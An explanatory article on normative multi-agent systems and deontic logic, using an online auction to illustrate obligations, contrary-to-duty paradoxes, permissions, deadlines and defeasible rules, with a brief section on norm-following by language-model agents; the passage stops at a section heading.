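# Normative multi-agent systems, deontic reasoning and electronic institutions

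## What a normative multi-agent system is

A normative multi-agent system is a set of interacting software agents together with explicit rules about what they must, may and must not do. Researchers began to build such systems in the 1990s, borrowing from law, sociology and the logic of obligation. They intended them for settings such as electronic markets and negotiation protocols, where programs written by different people interact and cannot all be trusted to behave properly.

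The word "agent" has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition. An agent is a computer system that acts in an environment without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in a shared environment, where one agent's actions can help or hinder the others.

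Many of the systems this field studies are also open. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, calls a system open if outsiders do not know its members' internal workings, the members need not share any idea of the common good, and nobody can predict their interactions. The members may break the rules by accident or on purpose. Artikis and Sergot therefore say, in *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems*, that someone has to specify what each member may do, must do and has the power to do.

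Boella and his co-authors use "norm" in the dictionary sense of "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", rather than in the sense of what most people do. In this sense, a norm in a software system is an explicit rule, stored in a form that a program can read. It states what an agent must, may or must not do, or what an act counts as.

### From social laws to a research field

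An early version of the idea came from robotics. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all of them. If the robots negotiated every encounter or relied on a central controller, the number of messages might overwhelm them. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the programmers agree on "social laws" beforehand. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two collide head-on, and they can pass each other without negotiating.

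They worked this out for robots on an n by n grid. For robots without sensors, their law prescribes a single winding loop through every square, which all robots follow without stopping. Robots cannot collide, and each reaches its goal in at most on the order of n² steps, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid to reach an adjacent square. For robots that can detect others one square away, they designed a looser law with one-way roads and first-come-first-served junctions, which lets robots plan routes close to the shortest. A good law restricts agents only as much as needed to keep them out of each other's way.

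All of these guarantees rest on the assumption that every programmer obeys the law and can rely on the others to do so. Nothing on the grid would detect a robot that broke the law by driving on the left.

In a 1993 passage quoted at length in Logrippo (2007), *Normative Systems*, the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot treated law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation as normative systems. By this they meant sets of interacting agents, human or artificial, whose behaviour one can usefully regard as governed by norms. Their worked example, in Jones and Sergot (1995), *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, was the library regulations of Imperial College London. A library cannot run on the assumption that every book comes back on time. Jones and Sergot argued that a designer needs deontic logic, the logic of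 obligation and permission, as soon as the difference between what ought to happen and what does happen has to be explicit.

Logrippo accepts most of this but points out that the difference often disappears in computing practice. When a rule "forbids" a packet, the firewall drops it. In such a system, "forbidden" means that something will not occur, which is not what lawyers mean by it.

The two lines met at a series of workshops. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa had founded one on deontic logic in computer science in 1991, and the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems took place in Hatfield, England, in April 2005. AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) already cover topics from electronic marketplaces to the role of emotions in conformity. Later meetings were held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and the 2012 meeting led to a book on the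 field, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013). *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment with language models that run competing firms, still traces the governance of agents back to Shoham and Tennenholtz.

The definition that came out of the Hatfield symposium has two parts. A normative multi-agent system, as Boella and his co-authors put it in 2006, combines a multi-agent system with normative systems such that

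- the agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and
- the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents can modify those norms.

They wanted the second clause because an earlier definition, by Jones and José Carmo, gave the agents no control over the norms. They also noted that their own definition makes no assumptions about how an agent works inside.

After four days of discussion, the 2007 workshop replaced this with a longer definition. It describes a multi-agent system organised by mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify and enforce norms, to deliberate about them, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, interpreted the new wording as a shift from a legal to an interactionist view. On the legal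 view, an authority issues norms and agents comply largely because of sanctions. On the interactionist view, norms grow out of the agents' own dealings, and blame or exclusion is often enough to sustain them without an official enforcer.

Workshop participants clearly favoured the newer view. When they voted on scenarios for the next generation of systems, more than half chose social ones, such as the virtual world Second Life, and fewer than a fifth chose electronic commerce run by central institutions. Existing systems did not yet reflect this view. Boella and his co-authors ranked them on a five-level scale, from norms that a designer fixes in advance, as on the robot grid, to norms that create a "new moral reality". They found no system above level three, where agents can add and remove norms under the system's own rules.

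### The auction

An example from the legal side shows most of the distinctions the field relies on. Suppose that software agents from many companies take part in an online auction, and that a buyer agent wins a lot. The house has these rules:

1. The winner must pay by noon the next day.
2. If the winner pays by noon, it must collect the lot.
3. If the winner does not pay by noon, it must not collect the lot.
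4. If the winner does not pay by noon, it owes a surcharge.

Rules 3 and 4 apply only once the buyer has broken rule 1. Logicians call obligations like these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the paradoxes they cause are the best known in deontic logic.

The rules contain obligations (to pay, to collect) and a prohibition (on collecting an unpaid lot). Each is usually definable in terms of the other, since to forbid an act is to oblige the agent to refrain from it. A permission, such as leave to bid on other lots in the meantime, is then the absence of a prohibition, but it is harder to handle in software than this definition suggests. Boella and his co-authors observed in 2006 that a programmer can write an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint and check whether behaviour satisfies it. A permission cannot be checked this way, because an agent that does not use it has done nothing wrong.

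All four rules regulate acts, and they presuppose facts that other rules create. A certain message is a bid only because a rule makes it count as one in this auction, and a certain announcement by the auctioneer counts as a sale for the same reason. Such rules are called counts-as or constitutive rules, and the facts they create, such as this buyer's ownership of that lot, are institutional facts. Whether an agent can create them depends on its institutional power. As Artikis and colleagues explain, if an agent without the power to bid sends the same message as an agent that has it, the price does not change. Its bid is invalid, which is different from being forbidden.

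A designer who wants agents to follow a rule can use regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation, a term from Jones and Sergot, makes violations impossible. For example, auction software can block a forbidden bid or treat it as void. Enforcement leaves violations possible but detects them and attaches consequences. Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a station whose gates open only for a valid ticket and a train that anyone can board at the risk of meeting an inspector. They add that even the gates only make violations rare, since a determined passenger can break them.

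The house can easily regiment Rule 3 by keeping the lot locked away until the money arrives. It cannot do the same for Rule 1, because a system can stop an agent from doing something but, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, cannot make an autonomous agent perform an act. The closest the house could come is to take the full price as a deposit before anyone bids, so that it never has to wait for payment.

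The auction house might well prefer not to make late payment impossible. A compulsory deposit would shut out every buyer whose funds arrive the next morning, and it would tie up the losing bidders' money. Sometimes nobody benefits if the buyer complies, for instance when the lot is found to be a forgery an hour before the noon deadline. In their 2008 article, Boella and his co-authors warn against habitually building norms into the infrastructure, because norms are general directives and no one can write them in advance to fit every case. They also regard a rising number of violations as a typical sign that a norm needs changing. If buyers could not pay late, the house would have no violations to show it that noon was a bad deadline.

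Enforcement is not always the better choice, because it works only if someone notices the violation and the penalty matters to the violator. The same article quotes an account of an online game in which troublemakers ran scams through throwaway characters, which they soon abandoned. Software agents can be just as disposable, and a surcharge can't be collected from an agent that no longer exists. If a designer does make violations possible, the rules must also specify what happens after one, as rules 3 and 4 do.

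### Programmed agents and learned agents

Researchers in this tradition who built the buyer as well as the auction often made the buyer a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a buyer might have the belief that the deadline is noon, the desire to keep its cash and the intention to pay at eleven. BDI models have no social attitudes, as Andrighetto and colleagues note, so the programmer has to add the obligation to pay as another item and write the procedure that weighs it against the desire to keep the cash. Anyone who wants to know why the agent paid late can inspect these items.

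In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, which are usually tool calls and messages. The obligation to pay may be stated in the model's instructions or may have influenced it through training, but no line of code determines how much weight the model gives it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a shift from explicit, machine-readable and verifiable norms to implicit, contextual and linguistic ones. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the older agents were controllable but limited, while the newer ones are flexible but often lack any normative grounding.

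The introduction to the AISB proceedings contrasts artificial systems with people because a programmer can build an artificial system, but not a person, never to violate a norm. The field once took this contrast for granted, and it holds for BDI agents. A language-model agent is like a person in this respect, at least in its own choices, because its developers train and instruct it without writing its behaviour rule by rule. This raises the question of what explicit norms add when the agent is a learned model.

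Part of the tradition looks ready to use with language models. An open system has always meant one whose designers cannot see inside the agents, so an auction house that checks messages and payments from outside doesn't need to know whether a BDI program or a language model sent them. The other half of the 2006 definition, an agent that decides whether to follow a norm, is more doubtful, though language models might fix a weakness of the older agents here. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out that someone had to translate each norm into logic by hand, whereas a language model can work from the ordinary wording. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) notes that agents in an open system cannot know all its norms in advance, since norms change, and proposes language-model agents that discover norms, reason about them and conform.

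The evidence that agents can discover norms is poor so far. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) placed language-model agents in a community of debaters where invented norms, which the models could not have seen in training, determined who got access to the debate. The baseline agents failed to learn the norms even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. When other members combined the real norm with meaningless habits, the agents copied both and kept copying the habits even under an explicit penalty. Members of an auction that publishes its rules do not have to infer them, but the auction must still check whether members comply.

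*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises a more radical objection. It argues that systems built by optimisation, including language models, can follow rules but cannot respond to norms, because norms depend on context in a way that no finite list of rules captures. The disagreement with the multi-agent tradition is partly verbal. What the paper calls rules, meaning explicit constraints that can be listed, is close to what Boella and his co-authors call norms, and the paper grants that developers can configure AI systems to follow those. If its argument is right, it counts against relying on the buyer's own judgement when the lot is a forgery and the rules don't cover the case, but the house could still lock up the lot until the money arrives.

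## Logics of obligation and permission

Suppose noon has passed and the buyer has not paid. The auction software now holds four rules and one fact, from which it has to work out what the buyer must do next. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", covers only what is the case, so it cannot express that the buyer ought to have paid. Deontic logic adds operators for what ought to be the case.

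### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched the modern subject in 1951. As McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, explain, he held that obligation and permission stand to each other as necessity and possibility do. A slightly stronger version of his system became known as standard deontic logic. It has one basic operator, O, where Op means "it ought to be that p", and it defines permission (P) and prohibition (F) from it:

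- Pp = ¬O¬p. Something is permissible if its negation is not obligatory.
- Fp = O¬p. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory.

One could equally start from P and define Op as ¬P¬p. To the truths of propositional logic and its usual rule of inference (from p and p → q, infer q), the system adds two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, then so is its "then" part.
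- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

Necessitation oddly makes every logical truth obligatory, so that the buyer ought to pay or not pay. Von Wright rejected the rule for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), logicians mostly keep it for convenience, because it places the system in a well-studied family of modal logics. The system omits the principle that Op implies p because people and programs sometimes violate obligations, although the corresponding principle for necessity is sound.

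The operators are defined in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everything obligatory in the original world happens. Op is true in a world if p holds in all of its ideal alternatives, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. Each world must have at least one ideal alternative. Otherwise p and ¬p would both hold vacuously in all of them, so Op and O¬p would both be true and D would fail.

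Let p stand for "the buyer pays by noon" and c for "the buyer collects the lot". Op and O(p → c) together imply Oc. Because Op is true, the buyer pays in every ideal world. The conditional p → c also holds in every ideal world, so the buyer collects in all of them, which means the buyer ought to collect. The axioms give the same result, since Op → Oc follows from O(p → c) by K.

Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger derived the same theorems in another way. They used a constant v, meaning "a violation has occurred", and defined Op as "necessarily, if not p, then v". All the standard theorems still hold under this definition, so the problems with them remain.

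One of these problems is Ross's paradox. It arises because whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, so a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Someone who burns the letter therefore fulfills the second duty.

### Chisholm's paradox

A more damaging puzzle comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in 1963 described a man named Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The auction has the same structure:

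1. The buyer ought to pay: Op
2. It ought to be that if the buyer pays, it collects: O(p → c)
3. If the buyer does not pay, it ought not to collect: ¬p → O¬c
4. The buyer does not pay: ¬p

These four statements look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, though, a contradiction is only a few steps away:

5. Op → Oc (from 2, by K)
6. Oc (from 1 and 5)
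7. O¬c (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬c (from 6, by D), which contradicts 7

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so software that used it to reason from contradictory premises could derive that the buyer owes nothing, or that the buyer owes a million euros.

The contradiction may come from the translation, which puts the O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, although the auction house worded the two rules alike. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬p → ¬c) removes the contradiction, but line 3 then follows from line 1, so rule 3 adds nothing. Since p → (¬p → ¬c) is a truth of propositional logic, we can derive O(¬p → ¬c) from Op by necessitation and K. By the same steps, Op also implies O(¬p → c), which on this reading means that a buyer who does not pay ought to collect.

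Writing both conditionals with the O inside is no better. Line 2 becomes p → Oc, which follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false. For the same reason, line 4 also implies p → O¬c. Once the buyer has missed the deadline, the software would accept any statement about what the buyer would have owed if it had paid.

Another quick fix is to drop axiom D and accept both Oc and O¬c. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives three reasons against this. The rules do not seem to put the buyer in a dilemma. In any system that keeps K and necessitation, a single dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Dropping D also does not remove a further problem, the pragmatic oddity.

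The buyer ought to pay by noon. It has not, so under Rule 4 it ought to pay the surcharge. Standard deontic logic combines the two into one obligation to pay by noon and also pay the surcharge for not having paid by noon. This is not a contradiction, but it is odd, since no auction house intends to impose such an obligation.

The contradiction comes from combining two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. Step 6 uses deontic detachment. The buyer ought to pay, and ought to collect if it pays, so it ought to collect. Step 7 uses factual detachment. The buyer has not paid, and a buyer that has not paid ought not to collect, so it ought not to collect. Both inferences look reasonable, but a logic that allows both without restriction puts the buyer under contradictory obligations.

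In the auction, the buyer's duties can be separated by time. Until noon the buyer can still pay, so it ought to pay and then collect the lot. After noon the violation can't be undone, and the buyer ought to leave the lot alone. This approach works for surcharges and for any other duty that begins when a deadline passes. It doesn't work for Chisholm's own example, as McNamara and Prakken point out, because Jones has to decide whether to tell the neighbours while he could still go. It also fails for a case that James Forrester published in 1984, in which Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. The duty to be gentle applies at the same moment as the violation. An auction could easily have a similar rule, such as one that forbids an agent to reveal its client's price limit but requires it to encrypt the message if it does.

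### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic has a primitive operator for conditional obligation, O(q | p), which means "it ought to be that q, given p". An unconditional Oq becomes O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth. Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks worlds from better to worse instead of just dividing them into ideal and non-ideal, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds.

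For the auction there are four kinds of world to rank. Counting violations of rules 1 to 3 gives this order:

| Buyer pays | Buyer collects | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none | best |
| yes | no | 2 | middle |
| no | no | 1 | middle |
| no | yes | 1 and 3 | worst |

In the best world, the buyer pays, so O(p | ⊤) is true. In the best world where it pays, it collects the lot, so O(c | p) is true. In the best world where it does not pay, it does not collect the lot, so O(¬c | ¬p) is true. All three rules are consistent with the fact that the buyer has not paid. Rule 3 is also no longer redundant, since swapping the bottom two rows would make it false and leave rule 1 true.

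This approach gives up factual detachment. The unconditional O(c | ⊤) is still true when the buyer has not paid, because the best world overall is still one where it pays and collects. The auction software needs to infer "it ought not to collect" from "it has not paid", but the logic doesn't support that inference. Many supporters of the approach therefore restore factual detachment in a restricted form, in which Oq follows from O(q | p) if p is settled. The software must then track which facts are settled as well as which are true. Once noon passes without payment, non-payment is clearly settled, but it is harder to say whether it is settled when the buyer announces at eleven that it won't pay.

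A second problem is that an obligation may not carry over when conditions are added. If the buyer ought to pay, one would expect that the buyer ought to pay if it is raining. The ranking doesn't guarantee this, because the best rainy worlds may not be among the best worlds. Yet some obligations should lapse when conditions are added. In an example from McNamara and Prakken, I should lend you a salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, argues that a usable logic should carry an obligation over to new circumstances unless something there cancels it.

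Parent also takes up an objection by the philosopher John Horty about exceptions. Suppose that the buyer ought to pay by noon, but ought not to on bank holidays. Then the buyer pays by noon in the best worlds overall, but not in the best bank-holiday worlds. No bank-holiday world is therefore among the best overall, which implies that there ought not to be bank holidays. In Horty's own example, one ought not to eat with one's fingers, except when served asparagus, and the ranking of worlds implies a duty not to be served asparagus.

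Parent's remedy ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. It tests obligations against the most normal worlds that fit the condition, and it does not count a general rule as broken where a more specific one overrides it. This blocks the absurd conclusion and keeps the general rule in force, but someone must specify what is normal as well as what is right. Defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it, handles exceptions more directly.

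### Norms without truth values

All the systems discussed so far treat "the buyer ought to pay" as a statement that can be true or false. Many philosophers have objected that a norm is neither, because one can obey, break or criticise it, but it describes nothing. Makinson and van der Torre (2003) respond to this objection in *What is Input/Output Logic?* by writing a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "in situation a, x is obligatory". The pair is not a formula, so one cannot negate it or join it to another with "and". They describe logic as the "secretarial assistant" of a set of norms, preparing the facts that go in and unpacking the obligations that come out.

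Their simplest operation is

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

where G is the set of norms, A the set of facts, and Cn(A) everything that follows logically from A. One first works out all the consequences of the facts. Then one collects the obligation x from each norm (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences. Finally, one adds everything that follows from the collected obligations.

If s stands for "the buyer pays the surcharge", the auction's norms are (⊤, p), (p, c), (¬p, ¬c) and (¬p, s). The only fact is ¬p, which meets the conditions ⊤ and ¬p but not p, so the first, third and fourth norms apply. The output is Cn({p, ¬c, s}), so the buyer ought to pay by noon, not collect, and pay the surcharge.

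The output is consistent because out₁ never reuses an obligation as a factual input. But it contains the pragmatic oddity, and it includes an obligation to pay by noon that can no longer be met. Stronger operations use outputs as inputs for further norms. The obligation to pay then triggers (p, c), so the buyer must both collect and not collect, and Chisholm's contradiction returns. Steen (2025) works through this for the original story of Jones and his neighbours in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*.

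In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre solve this problem by removing only as many norms as necessary to make the output consistent with the facts. In the auction, any set that includes (⊤, p) outputs p, which conflicts with ¬p. The other three norms produce no conflict, so they form the only maximal acceptable set. Its output is Cn({¬c, s}), so the obligations are to leave the lot and pay the surcharge. This is the result the auction house wanted, and the stronger operations that Steen examines also give it.

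A related proposal, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), builds the check into the individual rules, so each rule can yield only obligations consistent with the known facts.

One drawback of the constraint is that it removes the obligation to pay by noon from the output, although the buyer is in breach of it. Software that also has to record the breach must compare the facts with the unconstrained output. Makinson and van der Torre were unsure when to apply the constraint. They suggested that it suits facts that nobody can change, but perhaps not facts that somebody still could. At eleven o'clock, when the buyer has not paid yet but still can, the house would want p to stay in the output.

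The result can also depend on the wording of the rules, even when a change in wording looks harmless. Makinson and van der Torre use the example of a holiday cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. Given a dog, the constraint removes the first norm, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign. Splitting the first norm into "no fence" and "no dog" changes this. "No dog" still has to go, but "no fence" is consistent with the dog and conflicts only with the norm requiring a fence and a sign. There are now two largest acceptable sets of norms, one forbidding a fence and the other requiring a fence and a sign. If a cautious program keeps only what both outputs have in common, the owner no longer has to put up even the sign. If a bold program accepts everything in either output, the owner must both have a fence and not have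 one.

The constraint also moves computation up a level of difficulty. Even without it, checking whether a given obligation follows is as hard as checking whether a formula of propositional logic is valid, and no fast general method is known for that. Steen's program, rio, breaks the work into a series of standard satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist. It also computes a finite summary of everything that is obligatory, whereas earlier tools could only check one candidate obligation at a time. Without the summary, an agent in a new situation would have to guess which obligations to check and could miss some.

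Finally, treating norms as pairs limits what one can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when obligations appear only as outputs, it is unclear how to combine them with other statements. For example, "The seller believes that the buyer ought to pay" has no obvious translation.

### What remains in dispute

Hardly any logicians now think that standard deontic logic can represent a duty that arises from a violation, and Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard" a misnomer. But logicians agree much less on a solution, and no dyadic system has become the common reference point in its place. Those who favour factual detachment want a logic to guide action in the world as it is. Those who favour deontic detachment reply that people do not escape a duty, or whatever follows from it, by deciding to violate it. Forrester's murderer is a problem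 for supporters of factual detachment, because his intention to kill seems to give him a duty to kill gently. Supporters of deontic detachment have trouble explaining what conditional duties are for if nobody can ever act on them.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to satisfy both sides with two operators, one for what ought ideally to happen and one for what ought to happen given what the agent has decided. Ideally, the buyer ought to pay for the lot and collect it, but given what it has decided, it ought not to collect it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the buyer cannot do both, and that the theory does not make clear which "ought" it should act on.

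Whether a logic should allow real conflicts between obligations is just as unsettled. An agent that has promised the same afternoon to two clients seems to have two incompatible duties, which axiom D rules out. Weakening the logic enough to tolerate the conflict can also block harmless inferences, such as the agent's duty to deliver a letter to a third client. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that the whole debate is too complicated, and that since people handle the paradoxes with ease, a formal solution should be simple too. It proposes treating an obligation as a constraint that rules out certain worlds, never as a premise for further conclusions. This removes Chisholm's contradiction by giving up deontic detachment altogether.

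Parent proves that the obligations of the two-ranking system can be translated faithfully into constrained input/output logic, so the two repairs may be more similar than they appear. This suggests that a designer can choose between them without settling whether norms are true or false.

### Permission and the case no rule covers

Suppose the buyer resells the lot to another agent before collecting it, and the house's rules don't mention resale. Is this permitted? In standard deontic logic, Pp means ¬O¬p, so everything is either obligatory, forbidden or optional, and the logic can't represent resale as a matter the rules leave open. Broersen and colleagues call this view naive and say the field has since abandoned it.

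The usual remedy is to separate two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no prohibition on it follows from the rules. It is strongly permitted if a rule grants it or it follows from something a rule grants. Makinson and van der Torre call these negative and positive permission. In their notation, x is weakly permitted in situation a when ¬x is not in out(G, a). The resale is weakly permitted, but it is not strongly permitted because no rule grants anything of the kind.

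Weak and strong permission behave differently when new facts come in. Weak permission can disappear. For example, buyers in general may be allowed to bid on other lots, while buyers in debt are forbidden to. A program that clears an act on incomplete information may therefore have to withdraw the clearance later. Makinson and van der Torre's main form of strong permission carries over to more specific situations. To compute it, one treats a granted permission as if it were an obligation and derives what follows from it together with the real obligations, adding only one permission at a time. An agent that may spend its whole credit on lot 7, and may spend it on lot 8, does not thereby get permission to spend it on both.

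They also define a form of permission for people who write rules. This permission protects an act if forbidding the act would, under the existing obligations, also forbid something the rules expressly allow. If the house has told all buyers they may bid on other lots, it can't consistently add a ban for buyers in debt without first changing that permission. If bidding were only weakly permitted, the house could add the ban freely.

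Even an explicit permission can be awkward to formalise. A buyer told that it may pay by card or by transfer will assume that it may do either. Standard deontic logic does not support that inference, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows the problem with adding it as an axiom. The logic already lets us infer "you may pay by card or burn down the saleroom" from "you may pay by card", so with the new axiom it follows that you may burn down the saleroom.

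Logic alone cannot determine whether the software should allow the resale, because the answer depends on a default that the designers have to choose. If the software requires only weak permission, it allows the resale along with every harmful act that nobody thought to forbid, whereas requiring strong permission blocks the resale and every harmless act that nobody thought to allow. The software can also run both tests and record the results separately. An act that is neither forbidden nor expressly allowed then reveals a gap in the rules, which the software can refer to a person, and an act that is both forbidden and expressly allowed reveals a mistake in the rules.

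## Norms with exceptions, conflicts and deadlines

Before software can decide whether the buyer may resell the lot or owes a surcharge, someone has to write the auction's rules in a form that a program can run. A person reading "The winner must pay by noon the next day" assumes that the duty begins with the sale and ends with the payment, but rules written for a program must state both points explicitly.

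### The norm as a record

Systems of this kind usually store a norm as a record with fixed fields. The record that Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues designed for electronic contracts, in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, has five: the type of norm (obligation or permission), the agents it binds, its content, the condition that brings it into force and the condition that ends it. Other designs add a deadline and a sanction. Rule 1 of the auction then looks like this:

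| Field | Entry for rule 1 |
|---|---|
| Bearer | the winner of the lot |
| Deontic type | obligation |
| Content | the house has received the price |
| Activation condition | the auctioneer announces the sale |
| Deadline | noon the next day |
| Expiry condition | the price arrives, or the house cancels the sale |
| Sanction | a surcharge |

Designers disagree about how much belongs in the record. *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems* (García-Camino, 2010) compares two formats. One also lists how to detect a violation and how to repair the damage, while the other lists exceptions, rewards and the agents who benefit. Oren and colleagues leave sanctions out of the record and treat a penalty as a separate norm that becomes active when an agent violates the first. The auction house wrote rule 4 this way.

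The record is a template. When the auctioneer announces that a particular buyer has won lot 7, the program fills in the names and creates an active instance. The instance stays in force until its expiry condition holds, even if its activation condition stops holding before then. The buyer fulfills the norm if the money arrives by noon and violates it otherwise. Oren and colleagues also let a violated norm become "un-violated", as when an overdrawn account returns to credit.

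Violation and expiry are separate events. At one o'clock the buyer has broken rule 1 but still has to pay. García-Camino criticises one of the formats because it specifies when a norm starts but not whether an obligation survives its deadline.

### Two kinds of deadline

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, distinguish obligations to achieve something by a deadline from obligations to keep something true until then. A customer who must pay an invoice within 30 days has an achievement obligation. A customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account has a maintenance obligation. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, defines violation for each. If the obligation is in force from step n to step m, then the agent violates

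- an achievement obligation if its content is false at every step from n to m, and
- a maintenance obligation if its content is false at any step from n to m.

A monitor therefore has to wait for the deadline before it can report a breach of an achievement obligation, but it can report a breach of a maintenance obligation as soon as it happens. Rule 1 is an achievement obligation. Rule 3, which bars a buyer who has not paid from collecting the lot, is a maintenance obligation, like most prohibitions. An unpaid buyer breaches it immediately by taking the lot away.

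Some achievement obligations persist after the deadline, such as a duty to pay, because a late payment is still useful. Others lapse, such as a duty to deliver a wedding cake, which is no use after the wedding. Designers must also decide whether early performance counts. A company can't acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, but a buyer who already has money on deposit may have fulfilled rule 1 before the auction starts, if the auction house allows this.

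In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Governatori objects to writing these obligations in ordinary temporal logic, with "always" for maintenance and "sometimes" for achievement, because this leaves no room for permission. If a ban on collecting means "always not collect", then permission to collect, as the absence of the ban, means "not always not collect", or "sometimes collect". That is also the formula for an obligation to collect, so the program could not distinguish a buyer who may collect from one who must.

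### Rules that give way

Rules also have exceptions. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, lets a program draw a conclusion from a rule and withhold it when there is a good enough reason against it. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists its ingredients, with examples about birds:

- Facts are beyond dispute: Ethel is an emu.
- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions: emus are birds.
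- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence to the contrary: birds fly.
- A defeater (⤳) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one: a heavy animal might not fly.
- The superiority relation (>) ranks rules whose conclusions contradict each other: the rule that birds with broken wings do not fly beats the rule that birds fly.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds rules that create obligations (⇒O) and permissions (⇒P). To prove that q is obligatory, a program first looks for an obligation rule for q whose conditions all hold. It then checks that every rule for not-q, including permissions and defeaters, either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger rule for q that applies. If the attempt fails, the program can usually prove that q is not obligatory. But if the rules form a loop, as when the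 only rule for q has q's own obligation as its condition, the program can prove neither.

Suppose a lot sells on a Sunday, so that payment would normally be due by noon on Monday. Monday is a bank holiday, which moves the deadline to noon on Tuesday, and the buyer pays on Tuesday morning. The house has these rules:

```
r1: won          ⇒O  payMonday ⊗ surcharge
r2: won, holiday ⤳   ¬payMonday
r3: won, holiday ⇒O  payTuesday ⊗ surcharge
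```

The symbol ⊗ introduces a compensation: the surcharge becomes obligatory only if the payment before it was obligatory and the buyer did not make it. On Tuesday afternoon the facts are won, holiday, ¬payMonday and payTuesday. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Was payment on Monday obligatory? r1 supports this, and its condition holds. But r2 also applies, and no rule beats it. The program proves that payment on Monday was not obligatory.
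2. Was payment on Tuesday obligatory? r3 applies and there is no rule against it, so the answer is yes. The buyer paid on Tuesday and has fulfilled this obligation.
3. Does r1 require a surcharge? Only if payment on Monday was obligatory, and step 1 has ruled that out.
4. Does r3 require a surcharge? Only if the buyer missed Tuesday's deadline, which it did not. No other rule mentions a surcharge, so the buyer owes none.

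Without the holiday, r2 and r3 do not apply. Payment on Monday is obligatory, and because the buyer has not made it, the surcharge becomes obligatory under r1.

The superiority relation matters once an exception has its own exception. If the house wants cut flowers paid for by Monday noon even on a holiday, it can add a rule r4, "won, flowers ⇒O payMonday", and declare r4 > r2. For a lot of flowers, r2 still applies but r4 defeats it, so payment on Monday is obligatory again, and a buyer who waits until Tuesday owes the surcharge under r1. r1 doesn't need to be ranked above r2, because when several rules have the same conclusion, it is enough for one of them to defeat r2.

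The program has to run at the right time because the 2012 definition treats a payment as missed whenever it is absent from the facts. If the program applied r1 on the evening of an ordinary sale, it would require the surcharge at once. The 2007 system avoids this by attaching a time interval to every fact and obligation.

If a buyer does not pay for an auction lot, the buyer may have broken the rule requiring payment, or the rule may not have applied. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre, 2013) treats such a case as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the rule. The motive comes from law, where offenders should have as few chances as possible to excuse themselves by claiming that their case was exceptional.

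### Compensation chains

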